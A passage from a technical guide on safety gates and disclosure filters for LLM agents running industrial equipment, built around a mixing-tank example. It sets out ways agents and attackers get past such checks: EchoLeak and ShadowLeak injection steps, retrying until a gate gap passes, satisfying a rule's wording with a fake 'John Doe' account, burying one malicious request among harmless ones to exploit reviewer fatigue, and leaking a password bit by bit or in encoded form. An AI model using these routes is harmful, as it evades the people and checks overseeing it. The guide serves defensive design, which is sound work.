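Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for monitors that switch from an untrusted controller to a verified backup when a system gets close to the edge of its safe region. To tolerate *q* false channels, the monitor must still be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2*q* of them. Tolerating one false sensor among identical ones therefore requires three sensors. If the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same readings, so no monitor can tell them apart, however much computing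 power it has. The guarantee that a monitor can work when the condition holds assumes measurements without noise.

A gate with only two level sensors can still keep the tank safe by allowing heating only if both show at least 30 percent. An attacker who falsifies one sensor then can't damage the equipment by running the heater dry, but can stop production by blocking all heating.

A check can tolerate more false channels when some of its sensors are beyond the attacker's influence. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile network, three trusted counters raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six. Once the trusted channels are enough to determine the state, the check can tolerate all the others being false at the same time.

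For the tank, protecting one additional level sensor well therefore makes more sense than adding several to the same network. The additional sensor should use a different measuring principle, have its own cable to the gate, and be separate from the safety system's sensor.

### Readings that are too old

A reading that was accurate when taken can also cause the gate to make the wrong decision if it's out of date. The usual remedy is to timestamp each reading and set an age limit, so that the gate blocks any heating command if the level reading is, for example, more than five seconds old. The timestamp has to record when the sensor took the reading. If a data server adds a new timestamp each time it forwards a value, a reading from yesterday will look current.

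The clocks must also agree. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the largest possible clock difference from the age limit. If the limit is 5 seconds and the clocks can differ by 0.2 seconds, the gate should accept a calculated age of at most 4.8 seconds.

A fixed age limit can be too strict for a steady tank and too loose for one that is draining. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) proposes setting the expiry time by dividing the level's distance from its limit by its recent rate of change. If the level is 40 percent, the minimum is 30 percent and the level has recently changed by one percentage point per second, an approval expires after ten seconds. The ten seconds start at the reading, so they include the time the checker takes.

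Shraga and colleagues tested this in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Without the expiry rule, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system. With the rule, the range was 0 to 1.8 percent.

The rule predicts future changes from recent ones, so it can't anticipate an abrupt change. If the tank has been steady for an hour, an approval gets a long expiry time, even though a worker may open the drain a second later. A gate that runs in a millisecond can simply take a new reading and repeat the whole check just before it sends the command.

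### Changes between the check and the execution

Even a check just before sending leaves a short gap, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents that check a file or a web service's response and then act on it after it has changed. One of their remedies combines the check and the action in a single tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the remedies together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12 to 8 percent.

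D'Agati and colleagues examined the gap in industrial equipment. In their main example, an agent decides to restart a conveyor, but an operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command takes effect. The gate relies on a copy of the controller's state that is always slightly out of date. In their tests, the gate could miss a pause that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the agent submitted the command.

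The remedy is for the controller to make the last check itself, in the same scan that starts the conveyor. D'Agati and colleagues compared two such checks. An interlock checks whether the line is running. A version check uses a number that the controller increases whenever the line's state changes. Each command carries the number that was current when the gate checked the command, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed.

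| Last check | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, using a copy of the state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version check in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The share of more than half in the first row depends on when D'Agati and colleagues chose to pause the line, so it doesn't predict how often this would happen in a factory. The zeros follow from the design. The controllers were software programs with no real machinery attached.

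The danger of restarting after a completed pause depends on what happened during the pause. For example, while a heating command is waiting, a worker might drain the tank and refill it to the same 70 percent level with another product. An interlock on the level would allow the command, but a version check would refuse it because the level had changed in the meantime.

Version checks can also reject valid commands. When a single version number covered everything in the store, 100 unrelated updates per second caused the gate to reject 64 percent of valid commands. Using a number that covered only the values each command depended on avoided these rejections. But if one of those values was a constantly changing pressure, the gate still rejected 37 percent of the commands that depended on it. The best version number for such signals changes only when the condition becomes true or false. For the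 tank, it would change when the level crosses 30 percent, but it would miss a change of product if the level stayed above 30 percent.

How much this matters depends on how long commands wait. In a production log from a job shop, fewer than 1 percent of decisions became outdated within a minute, unless they were made just as a machine became free. Of the decisions that waited an hour, for example for a person's approval, 5 to 43 percent became outdated. A gate should therefore always repeat its checks after a person approves a command.

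A gate shouldn't hold back a command that stops equipment, such as "turn the heating off", just because a reading is old. D'Agati and colleagues exempt stop commands from these checks and use them to cancel earlier commands. In one test without the cancellation, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop command for the same equipment, compared with none when it was used.

Software can sometimes close the gap between the check and the action with a lock, which prevents other programs from changing the data until the action is complete. In 36 episodes of a test by Zheng and colleagues, another program changed a database between the last check and the action. Every method that relied only on earlier checks by language models carried out the same 12 unsafe actions. A guard that locked the database, checked all the conditions and then acted carried out no unsafe actions in these episodes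 or in the other 180. A guard that checked only some of the conditions allowed 16 unsafe actions when it checked them in a separate step beforehand, and nine when it locked the database first.

At the tank, a lock can stop other programs from opening the inlet valve while the PLC checks and starts a heating command, but not a worker from opening the drain by hand.

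## Deciding what happens after a command is blocked

When a gate blocks a command, the equipment carries on with whatever it was already doing. This is usually fine for the mixing tank, because most of its rules prevent something from starting, and the tank can safely stay cold. It can be dangerous for a moving car. *From Refusal to Recovery* gives the example of a self-driving car that approaches an obstacle at high speed and crashes because the agent refuses to steer. A gate that blocks the steering command and does nothing else would cause the same crash.

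The designer therefore has to choose a response to each block, and every option is dangerous somewhere.

| Response | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The tank is cold and the valve is closed | A car is heading for an obstacle |
| Hold the last approved command | The tank stays at 60 degrees while the agent reconsiders | A robot keeps its last speed and drives into a wall |
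| Substitute a safe command | The gate lowers a robot's speed to the limit | The gate shortens a filling, and the agent doses the batch as if the tank had received the full amount |
| Let the agent try again | The agent used the wrong unit and can correct it | The agent varies an unsafe command until one version passes |
| Hand over to a certified controller | A simple controller can still stabilise the plant | The handover comes too late |
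| Ask a person | The decision can wait an hour | Nobody answers, or somebody approves without reading |

The first two responses can have the same effect on one machine and opposite effects on another. Some robots stop when they no longer receive speed commands, while the tank's PLC keeps its temperature target until it receives a new one. An engineer has to find out how the machine behaves without new commands before relying on either response.

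The simplex approach hands control to a certified controller, and it works only if something detects the problem in time. In simulated robot trials by Qin and colleagues, conditions sometimes changed after a command was approved. Their monitoring layer detected 61.3 percent of violations during execution. It reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent, and 90.7 percent of recoveries succeeded.

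### A guardrail that learns to steer away

*From Refusal to Recovery* presents ReGuard, which replaces a dangerous command with a better one. It learns when to intervene and what to do instead.

The method starts from a margin *ℓ*(*s*), the distance between the current state *s* and failure. For the car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it steers as well as possible from now on:

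*V* = max<sub>steering policies</sub> ( min<sub>times *t*</sub> *ℓ*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) )

For each action the agent proposes, ReGuard estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle with the best possible steering afterwards. An estimate of 2 means the car would clear every obstacle by at least two metres, and a negative estimate means it would crash however it steered. ReGuard lets the action through if the estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

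Nobody can calculate the value exactly from a text description of the road, so the developers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate it. Training took place in a simulator that scored the model on what happened to the car. In the main test, ReGuard steered the car the whole time. It reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5 percent. A version of the guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state reached it in 85.2 percent.

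The developers then used ReGuard to protect three other models and compared it with a classifier that could only stop the car. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. With it, the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Giving the classifier a recovery policy hardly helped, because it had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash immediately, when it was often too late to steer away.

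ReGuard's weakness is its monitor, which flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which the recovery policy would fail to save the car. The monitor overestimated the policy's ability to recover, and an engineer can't fix this by correcting a number, as they could with a rule. ReGuard also learns one fixed safety specification, so changing it requires more training. That training needs a simulator that can reliably determine whether an outcome was safe.

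A designer could combine the two approaches by having a learned model generate the recovery and fixed code check it against a plant model. If the recovery fails the check, the car brakes. This design can still use the recoveries that the learned model finds, but the check must begin early enough for braking to work.

### Why retries turn a filter into a search

Most gates for LLM agents return an error and let the agent try again. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that retries change what the gate does, because the agent keeps proposing commands in the same state until one passes. The gate's rules then determine which command the agent ends up with. If those rules have a gap, the agent will find it more often than tests of single commands suggest.

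Suppose a gate wrongly passes 2 percent of the unsafe commands an agent might try. If the agent tries 20 variants and each independently has a 2 percent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33 percent. Repeating an identical command doesn't help the agent, but slightly changing a value in it might.

An agent can also follow a rule's wording without serving its purpose. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop in which a customer declined to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account and carried on.

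Sah and colleagues tested two small models on airline and retail tasks, with a language model checking each action. The agents completed the task after a rejection at best about a quarter of the time, and hardly ever in some settings. But they succeeded in only 21.3 percent of episodes with no errors or rejections, and in 18.7 percent of those with rejections alone, so the low recovery rates reflect the models' weakness more than the effect of blocking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has independently replicated the study.

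The checker allowed three attempts per turn and then accepted the last one, even if it failed the check, so that the experiment could continue. On a physical machine, this would let a command through after three rejections. Only 28 episodes reached the limit. In these, the checker gave the same reason all three times and only one episode ended in success, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

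Reaching the retry limit should trigger a safe response. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a limit for a coding agent. When a classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and alerts a person, or ends the process if no one is available. Returning the reason makes false blocks less disruptive, because the agent can often correct its command immediately. However, a compromised agent can also use the reason to learn where the limits are.

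### Admitting a repair one step at a time

Retries are most useful when the equipment already has a problem that takes the agent several steps to fix. But TwinGridShield releases a command only if the predicted grid state is within all limits. If two lines are overloaded and the first step can relieve only one of them, TwinGridShield blocks that step because the other line would still be overloaded. It blocks every other partial repair for the same reason.

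A looser gate could add up the overloads and allow any step that lowers the total. Zhou and colleagues show why this is unsafe. Suppose two lines are overloaded by 10 units each, and the agent proposes a step that would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The gate would allow the step because the total falls from 20 to 19.1, even though the overload on one line nearly doubles.

| | Before | After | Highest value SiLR allows |
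|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 10 | 19 | 10.5 |
| Line 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| Total | 20 | 19.1 | no rule |

The step lowers the total overload, so a gate that uses the total allows it, even though line 1's overload nearly doubles and the line may soon trip. A gate that blocks only new overloads also allows the step, because both lines were already overloaded.

SiLR, the gate that Zhou and colleagues developed, runs each proposal on a copy of the simulated grid and applies three tests:

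1. The command is valid and its values are in range.
2. Every line that is overloaded afterwards was overloaded before.
3. No existing overload grows by more than 5 percent, or by more than 0.001 units if that is larger.

The step in the example fails the third test, because 19 is more than 10.5. The agent then proposes something else.

A better score would not solve the problem. Suppose that in one state only line A is overloaded, by 2 units, and in another A and B are overloaded by 0.9 each. Moving from the first state to the second creates a new overload on B, and moving back more than doubles the overload on A. SiLR rejects both moves. But under any single score, one of these states is at least as good as the other, so a gate that admits every step that doesn't worsen the score admits at least one of the moves. A gate that lets the score worsen slightly would still admit that move, and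 could admit others.

### How well the agent recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested the gates on a small simulated grid, with the model Qwen3-14B as the agent. The agent had eight steps to clear all the overloads and up to three proposals per step. They first ran 21 episodes in three scenarios, then 120 episodes in all 24 scenarios that needed several steps.

| What the gate admits | Recovered, of 21 | Recovered, of 120 |
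|---|---|---|
| Only a step that clears every overload | 0 | 0 |
| Any step that keeps the total from rising more than 5% | 9 | 96 |
| Any step that causes no new overload | 20 | 113 |
| Only steps that pass all three SiLR tests | 21 | 120 |

Without any gate, the agent recovered in one of the 21 episodes. Besides preventing harm, the gate made the agent look for a better step after each rejection. The total-based gate often accepted the first step that lowered the total and then got stuck. Changing its 5 percent allowance to 0, 10 or 20 percent made the results worse.

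The 24 scenarios were favourable. Zhou and colleagues selected them from a pool of 600 because a conventional optimiser could solve them in several steps, and left out 252 in which it couldn't remove every overload. An operator with such an optimiser might not need a language model for this job. The comparison between gates is still fair because all the gates were tested on the same scenarios.

Zhou and colleagues looked for repairs that a strict rule would block because they must make one line worse before they make the grid better. In each of 689 solvable scenarios with both voltage and line limits broken, they found at least one order of steps that SiLR would admit throughout. The agent may still fail to find that order. When they tried SiLR on a simulation of building energy use, the agent recovered in 10 to 15 of 15 episodes, depending on the model. In the worst case, SiLR admitted every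 proposal, but the agent never proposed the last step.

### What a compromised agent could still do

In another 60 episodes, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions or added false text to its observations, such as a statement that all readings were normal. The gate used the simulator's own state, so this text did not affect it. No attack left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, and none produced a false report of recovery.

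A separate test used 120 cases in which a step concentrates the overload on one line, as in the example. The total-based gate admitted 43 of these steps, and the gate against new overloads admitted 11. SiLR admitted none, as expected, because its third test forbids them. The 11 steps that passed the gate against new overloads show why SiLR needs that test, which the recovery results alone (20 against 21) barely do.

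One of the attacks in the 60 episodes was an instruction to stall by proposing tiny changes that neither harmed nor repaired the grid. SiLR allows such changes. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it makes the grid worse or falsely reports recovery, so stalling can't raise the attack success rate even if the grid never recovers. On a real grid, an overloaded line can trip while the agent stalls. Recovery is a liveness property, meaning something that must eventually happen, and a gate that only blocks commands can't enforce it. The operator therefore needs a deadline after which another controller or a person takes over.

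The 5 percent allowance also applies to each step separately, so an overload of 10 can grow to 10 × 1.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 14.8, over eight admitted steps. A gate could prevent this by comparing the overload at each step with the line's smallest overload since the incident began. SiLR's guarantee, like TwinGridShield's, depends on an accurate model of the grid.

### Blocking as the attacker's goal

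A gate that fails closed gives an attacker a second way to cause damage. Someone who can't get a dangerous command through may settle for stopping production, and it's often easier to trigger a block than to avoid one. If the tank's software shuts everything down after three blocked commands, an attacker can ruin the batch with a line in the maintenance log that gets the agent to send a forbidden valve command three times, even though the gate correctly blocks each one.

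The software should therefore stop the agent and leave the process to conventional automation. The PLC can hold the last approved temperature or cool the batch, whichever an engineer has chosen for that stage of the recipe.

Guard models are open to attacks of this kind even when nobody proposes a forbidden command. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found strings of about 30 harmless-looking characters that made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97 percent of users' requests. The attacker had to know the guard model's parameters and be able to add text to the requests. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack in which planted text makes a guard model reason at length, slowing the system by a factor of up to 148. If the system allows actions when the guard model times out, an attacker can use this delay to bypass the guard.

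A gate that runs simulations needs a limit on how many proposals it accepts per minute, or it can be overloaded. A gate with fixed rules is much harder to overload, because simple comparisons take almost no time.

False blocks also wear down the people who deal with them. Suppose a plant's gate checks 200 safe commands a day, wrongly blocks 2 percent of them and alerts an operator each time. That makes about 120 false alerts a month. If the agent proposes one dangerous command that month, the operator has to spot that alert among 120 false ones.

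### How well people review what machines propose

People catch fewer dangerous commands than designers tend to assume, though asking a person is the usual way to handle a difficult case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. The researchers once replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

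Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Professionals with a plant to protect might be more careful. However, Anthropic reports that its real users approve 97 percent of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

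Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that a decision-support system improved the performance of industrial control room operators and reduced their workload. But operators who came to depend on it could lose track of what the plant was doing, which they need to know to notice a bad proposal.

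The wording of an approval request makes a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an office agent's actions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

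| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The command, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the fall from 55.0 to 24.2 percent is too large to be chance. For the tank, "Set temperature target to 60?" is a poor request because it omits that the level is 10 percent and that the heater would run dry.

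Even with the best request, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. If operators did no better and could override every block, they would release about 24 of every 100 unsafe commands the gate caught. An operator's approval should therefore settle only questions that the rules leave open, such as whether a batch is worth saving. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can change it after a proper review.

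### Using the reviewer's attention sparingly

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when a guard sends too many requests to one person. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds their capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each additional request, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability on the 45th request is 100 − 2 × 20 = 60 percent.

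An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious guard that refers 88 percent of harmless actions sends the reviewer 44 of them, so the malicious action is the 45th request and has a 40 percent chance of approval. With a guard that refers only 26 percent, the malicious action is the 14th request, and the reviewer is still fresh.

Turan also found that, for a capacity of 25, referring every action let more danger through (57 percent) than referring about two thirds of them (42 percent). This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the exact numbers depend on a decline that Turan chose rather than measured. Anthropic's fall from 17 to 5 percent supports the general direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft also wants to refer only high-impact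 or uncertain actions to people.

A normally manageable number of requests for human help can become too many when every machine meets the same problem at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

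The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo has since been giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can decide on their own more often.

These cars aren't LLM agents, but a plant with many agents and one operator could have the same problem in a power cut. Each request to a person therefore needs a time limit and a default action if nobody answers. At the tank, a request to start heating can expire. If the batch is already hot and would spoil, the PLC should hold its temperature while the level is safe, and turn the heating off if it isn't.

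## Stopping the agent from disclosing sensitive information

An agent that never sends a bad command can still give away a plant's secrets in an ordinary email. Some, such as the PLC's password and network address, give direct access. Others help an attacker plan. The control logic shows which sensor the heater depends on, the alarm limits show how far someone can push the process before anyone notices, and a site layout shows where the drain is.

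In a home, even usage data can be sensitive. The home energy agent by El Makroum and colleagues writes an on-off schedule for each appliance in 15-minute steps. It charges the car before the owner has to leave, so anyone who sees the schedule can guess when the house will be empty.

### One status report from the tank

Suppose the tank's agent writes this email to a valve supplier:

```
To: service@valves.example
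The inlet valve (serial 7304 1188 2650 9317) took 9 seconds to close today.
The level is 70 percent and the minimum for heating is 30 percent.
The PLC is at 10.20.4.17, password Kestrel-88. Ask for Greta Lindholm.
Please charge a new valve to card 4111 1111 1111 1111.
```

A disclosure filter can apply several tools to it.

| Tool | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Permits only listed recipients | The supplier is on the list, so the email can go |
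| Exact matching | Searches for each secret on the plant's own list | Removes the password |
| Pattern | Searches for a typical form, such as four numbers separated by dots | Removes the network address |
| Pattern with a checksum | Also tests whether the digits satisfy a formula | Removes the card number but keeps the serial number |
| Name finder | A small trained model looks for people's names | Removes "Greta Lindholm" |
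| Planted marker | Blocks any text with a made-up string that the owner has hidden in a confidential file | Finds nothing, because the agent didn't copy the file |

The checksum for payment cards doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of all the digits must then be a multiple of ten. The card number passes with a sum of 30, while the valve's serial number fails with 62. About one in ten random numbers also passes.

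According to *SurrogateShield* (2026), Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines pattern-based recognisers with a name finder, then replaces, masks or hashes what they find. The recognisers are rule-based code that an engineer can read. The name finder is a neural network that gives repeatable results, but an engineer can't inspect how it reaches them.

Planted markers are also used against prompt injection. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) mentions a defence called Rebuff that combines them with other checks. A marker reveals only verbatim copying, because an agent that summarises the file will probably leave the marker out.

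After filtering, the email reads:

```
The inlet valve (serial 7304 1188 2650 9317) took 9 seconds to close today.
The level is 70 percent and the minimum for heating is 30 percent.
The PLC is at [IP_ADDRESS_1], password [SECRET_1]. Ask for [PERSON_1].
Please charge a new valve to card [CREDIT_CARD_1].
```

The filter removed the card number and the contact's name, which the supplier needed, but left in the minimum level for heating, which the supplier should not have. It is hard to write a pattern that matches this limit but not the level reading, because both are percentages.

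Building the email from separate fields would be safer. Code could insert only the serial number and the closing time into a fixed sentence. The password should never have reached the agent, because only the command gate needs it and someone could extract it from the model.

### How accurate pattern-based redaction is

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a filter finds, and precision is the share of the items it redacts that are sensitive. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 100 synthetic CVs. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used text from maths tutoring, and *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages.

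| Test set | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs | Patterns, plus the CV owner's name | Not reported | 88.9% |
| CVs | Presidio with three extra patterns and the owner's name | Not reported | 100% |
| Maths tutoring | Presidio | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| 25 languages, least sensitive items | Presidio | Not reported | 23% |
| 25 languages, most sensitive items | Presidio | Not reported | 7% |

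The CVs were an easy test because they all had the same layout and the names came from short lists. The patterns still missed all 100 referee names, since a name has no fixed form. Presidio found them, but it also mistook "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name until Yashwant and colleagues added a list of words to ignore. Presidio took about 38 milliseconds per CV, which is negligible compared with a typical model call of nine seconds.

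Vats and colleagues tested 51 types of personal information, including religion and criminal records. Presidio missed almost all instances of many of these types. An engineer could add patterns for some of them, such as foreign identity numbers, but could hardly write one for a person's religion. Presidio also found only 2 percent of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model given the same task, found 77 percent of the most sensitive items and 84 percent of the partial mentions.

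Of the three, the tutoring text is the most like a plant report because it is full of numbers. About three quarters of Presidio's redactions there were wrong, mostly because it flagged mathematics as identifiers. A filter with that precision could remove the readings that make a status report useful.

These tests all measure detection of personal information, so they give no error rate for control logic or alarm limits. Filters may also perform poorly on maintenance logs, since *PIIBench* (2026) notes that rule-based tools such as Presidio miss usernames in log files. To measure a filter's accuracy, a plant owner has to label some of the plant's own reports and test the filter on them.

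### What string matching misses

A filter that searches for the password "Kestrel-88" won't find "the small falcon, a hyphen, then eighty-eight". It also misses "Turmfalke-88", which uses the German word for kestrel, and `S2VzdHJlbC04OA==`, which is the password in Base64, a common encoding. As with the input filter, an engineer can't list every way to write it.

Sensitive information can also be spread over several messages that are each harmless alone. One email might mention that deliveries stop at six, another that the night operator looks after two buildings, and a third that the tank's drain is beside the loading door. Someone who reads all three can work out when and where to drain the tank unseen.

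*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of a model's output. The paper assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in a code when told to, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the recipient can read. It also requires that if a filter forbids a message, it must forbid every coded version the recipient could decode.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a filter permits some messages and forbids others. Someone can write a codebook in which a permitted message, such as "The valve is sticking", stands for a forbidden one, such as "The password is Kestrel-88". If the recipient might have this codebook, the filter must also forbid "The valve is sticking". The same reasoning applies to every other permitted message, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

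The proof is valid, but it is weak evidence of how often a real filter fails. Under its definition, a message is forbidden if any code could turn it into a secret, however unlikely that code is. The codebook in the example would be useless to an attacker, because anyone who can write the password into it already knows the password. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually need a general method, such as encryption. Encrypted text often looks like gibberish, and a filter that requires a strict format can reject it. The proof also doesn't apply to accidental leaks, which involve no code. If the agent pastes the password into an email, exact matching finds it.

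Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works against a strict format. If the filter permits only the messages "OK" and "Fault", an attacker could tell the model to send "OK" when the next bit of the password is 0 and "Fault" when it is 1. Kestrel-88 has ten characters of eight bits each, so 80 messages would reveal it.

This attack needs a model that knows the password, is free to choose between the two words, and can send 80 messages. An engineer can keep the password out of the model's context, use ordinary code to choose the word from the sensor readings, and set the filter to limit the agent to one report a day.

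It is harder to stop someone from assembling a secret out of harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. In their example, a user asks in separate conversations for a company email with an attachment, a program that records keystrokes and a program that emails a file, which together make a tool for stealing passwords. A filter could check a record of everything the agent had sent for such combinations, but someone would have to list them in advance. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on judging text and more on ordinary security measures, such as controlling who can access which data.

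### EchoLeak and the picture that carried data out

A filter that checks only what people read can miss data that leaves through the software displaying it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot but reads like a request to a colleague. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
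2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Two rule-based checks should have prevented this. One removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual notation, in which the address directly follows the link text. The researchers used another valid notation that puts the address on a separate line. The other check let the software load images only from an allowlist of domains. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the researchers sent their request through that service.

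Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the second notation from external content. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how Amazon had closed a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business more simply, by not displaying links. Plant software could show the agent's reports as plain text, which would stop both links and images.

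Plain text wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden instructions made the agent collect data from the user's inbox and open a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's company might see no trace of it on its network. A disclosure filter therefore has to check every address the agent opens as well as every message it sends. Toyoda and colleagues found that scripts can open network connections that bypass a gateway, so the filter also needs a firewall behind it.

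### Blocking data by its origin

Information-flow control uses labels that, like CaMeL's tags, stay with the data and record who may read it. It doesn't try to recognise secrets in the text. *Flowsh* (2026) states the usual rule that data may leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose the operator and the engineer may read the tank's recipe, and the engineer and the supplier may read the valve log. Only the engineer may read a text based on both, because only the engineer may read both sources. The filter therefore blocks an email to the supplier that draws on the recipe, even if the agent has translated or encoded the recipe's contents.

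Code can't determine which parts of a language model's input affected its output, so it has to assume that all of them did. Once the agent has read the recipe, the code must block even a message such as "Please send a new valve" to the supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can end up with every label, which makes the labels useless.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a system that reduces this problem. Like CaMeL, FIDES can keep restricted data away from the planner, the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a name for the data, such as `recipe_1`, which it can pass to a tool. If the planner needs information about the contents, an isolated model reads them and can return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently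 because it carries only one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark also used for Progent and CaMeL. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
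|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Team messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The agent completed little more than half as many banking and messaging tasks with FIDES as without it. Some of this drop came from GPT-4o's trouble with named data. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. The test measured resistance to attackers, so it doesn't show how many accidental leaks FIDES would prevent.

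FIDES stops data from flowing directly into a message, but outsiders can sometimes still infer confidential data from what the agent does. If the agent orders a particular spare part only when the recipe calls for high temperatures, the supplier can learn something about the recipe from the order. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks because doing so would block almost every visible action after the agent reads confidential data.

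*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses accidental leaks more directly. Before each step, the system estimates which parts of the conversation the agent needs and hides any others whose labels are more restrictive. If the agent then proposes a tool call that the labels don't permit, the system asks the user. One version makes the estimate with a second LLM, and another uses a small trained network. Zhong and colleagues tested both on 37 hand-written tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking.

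| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks where it should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask before every tool call | 11 | 0 |
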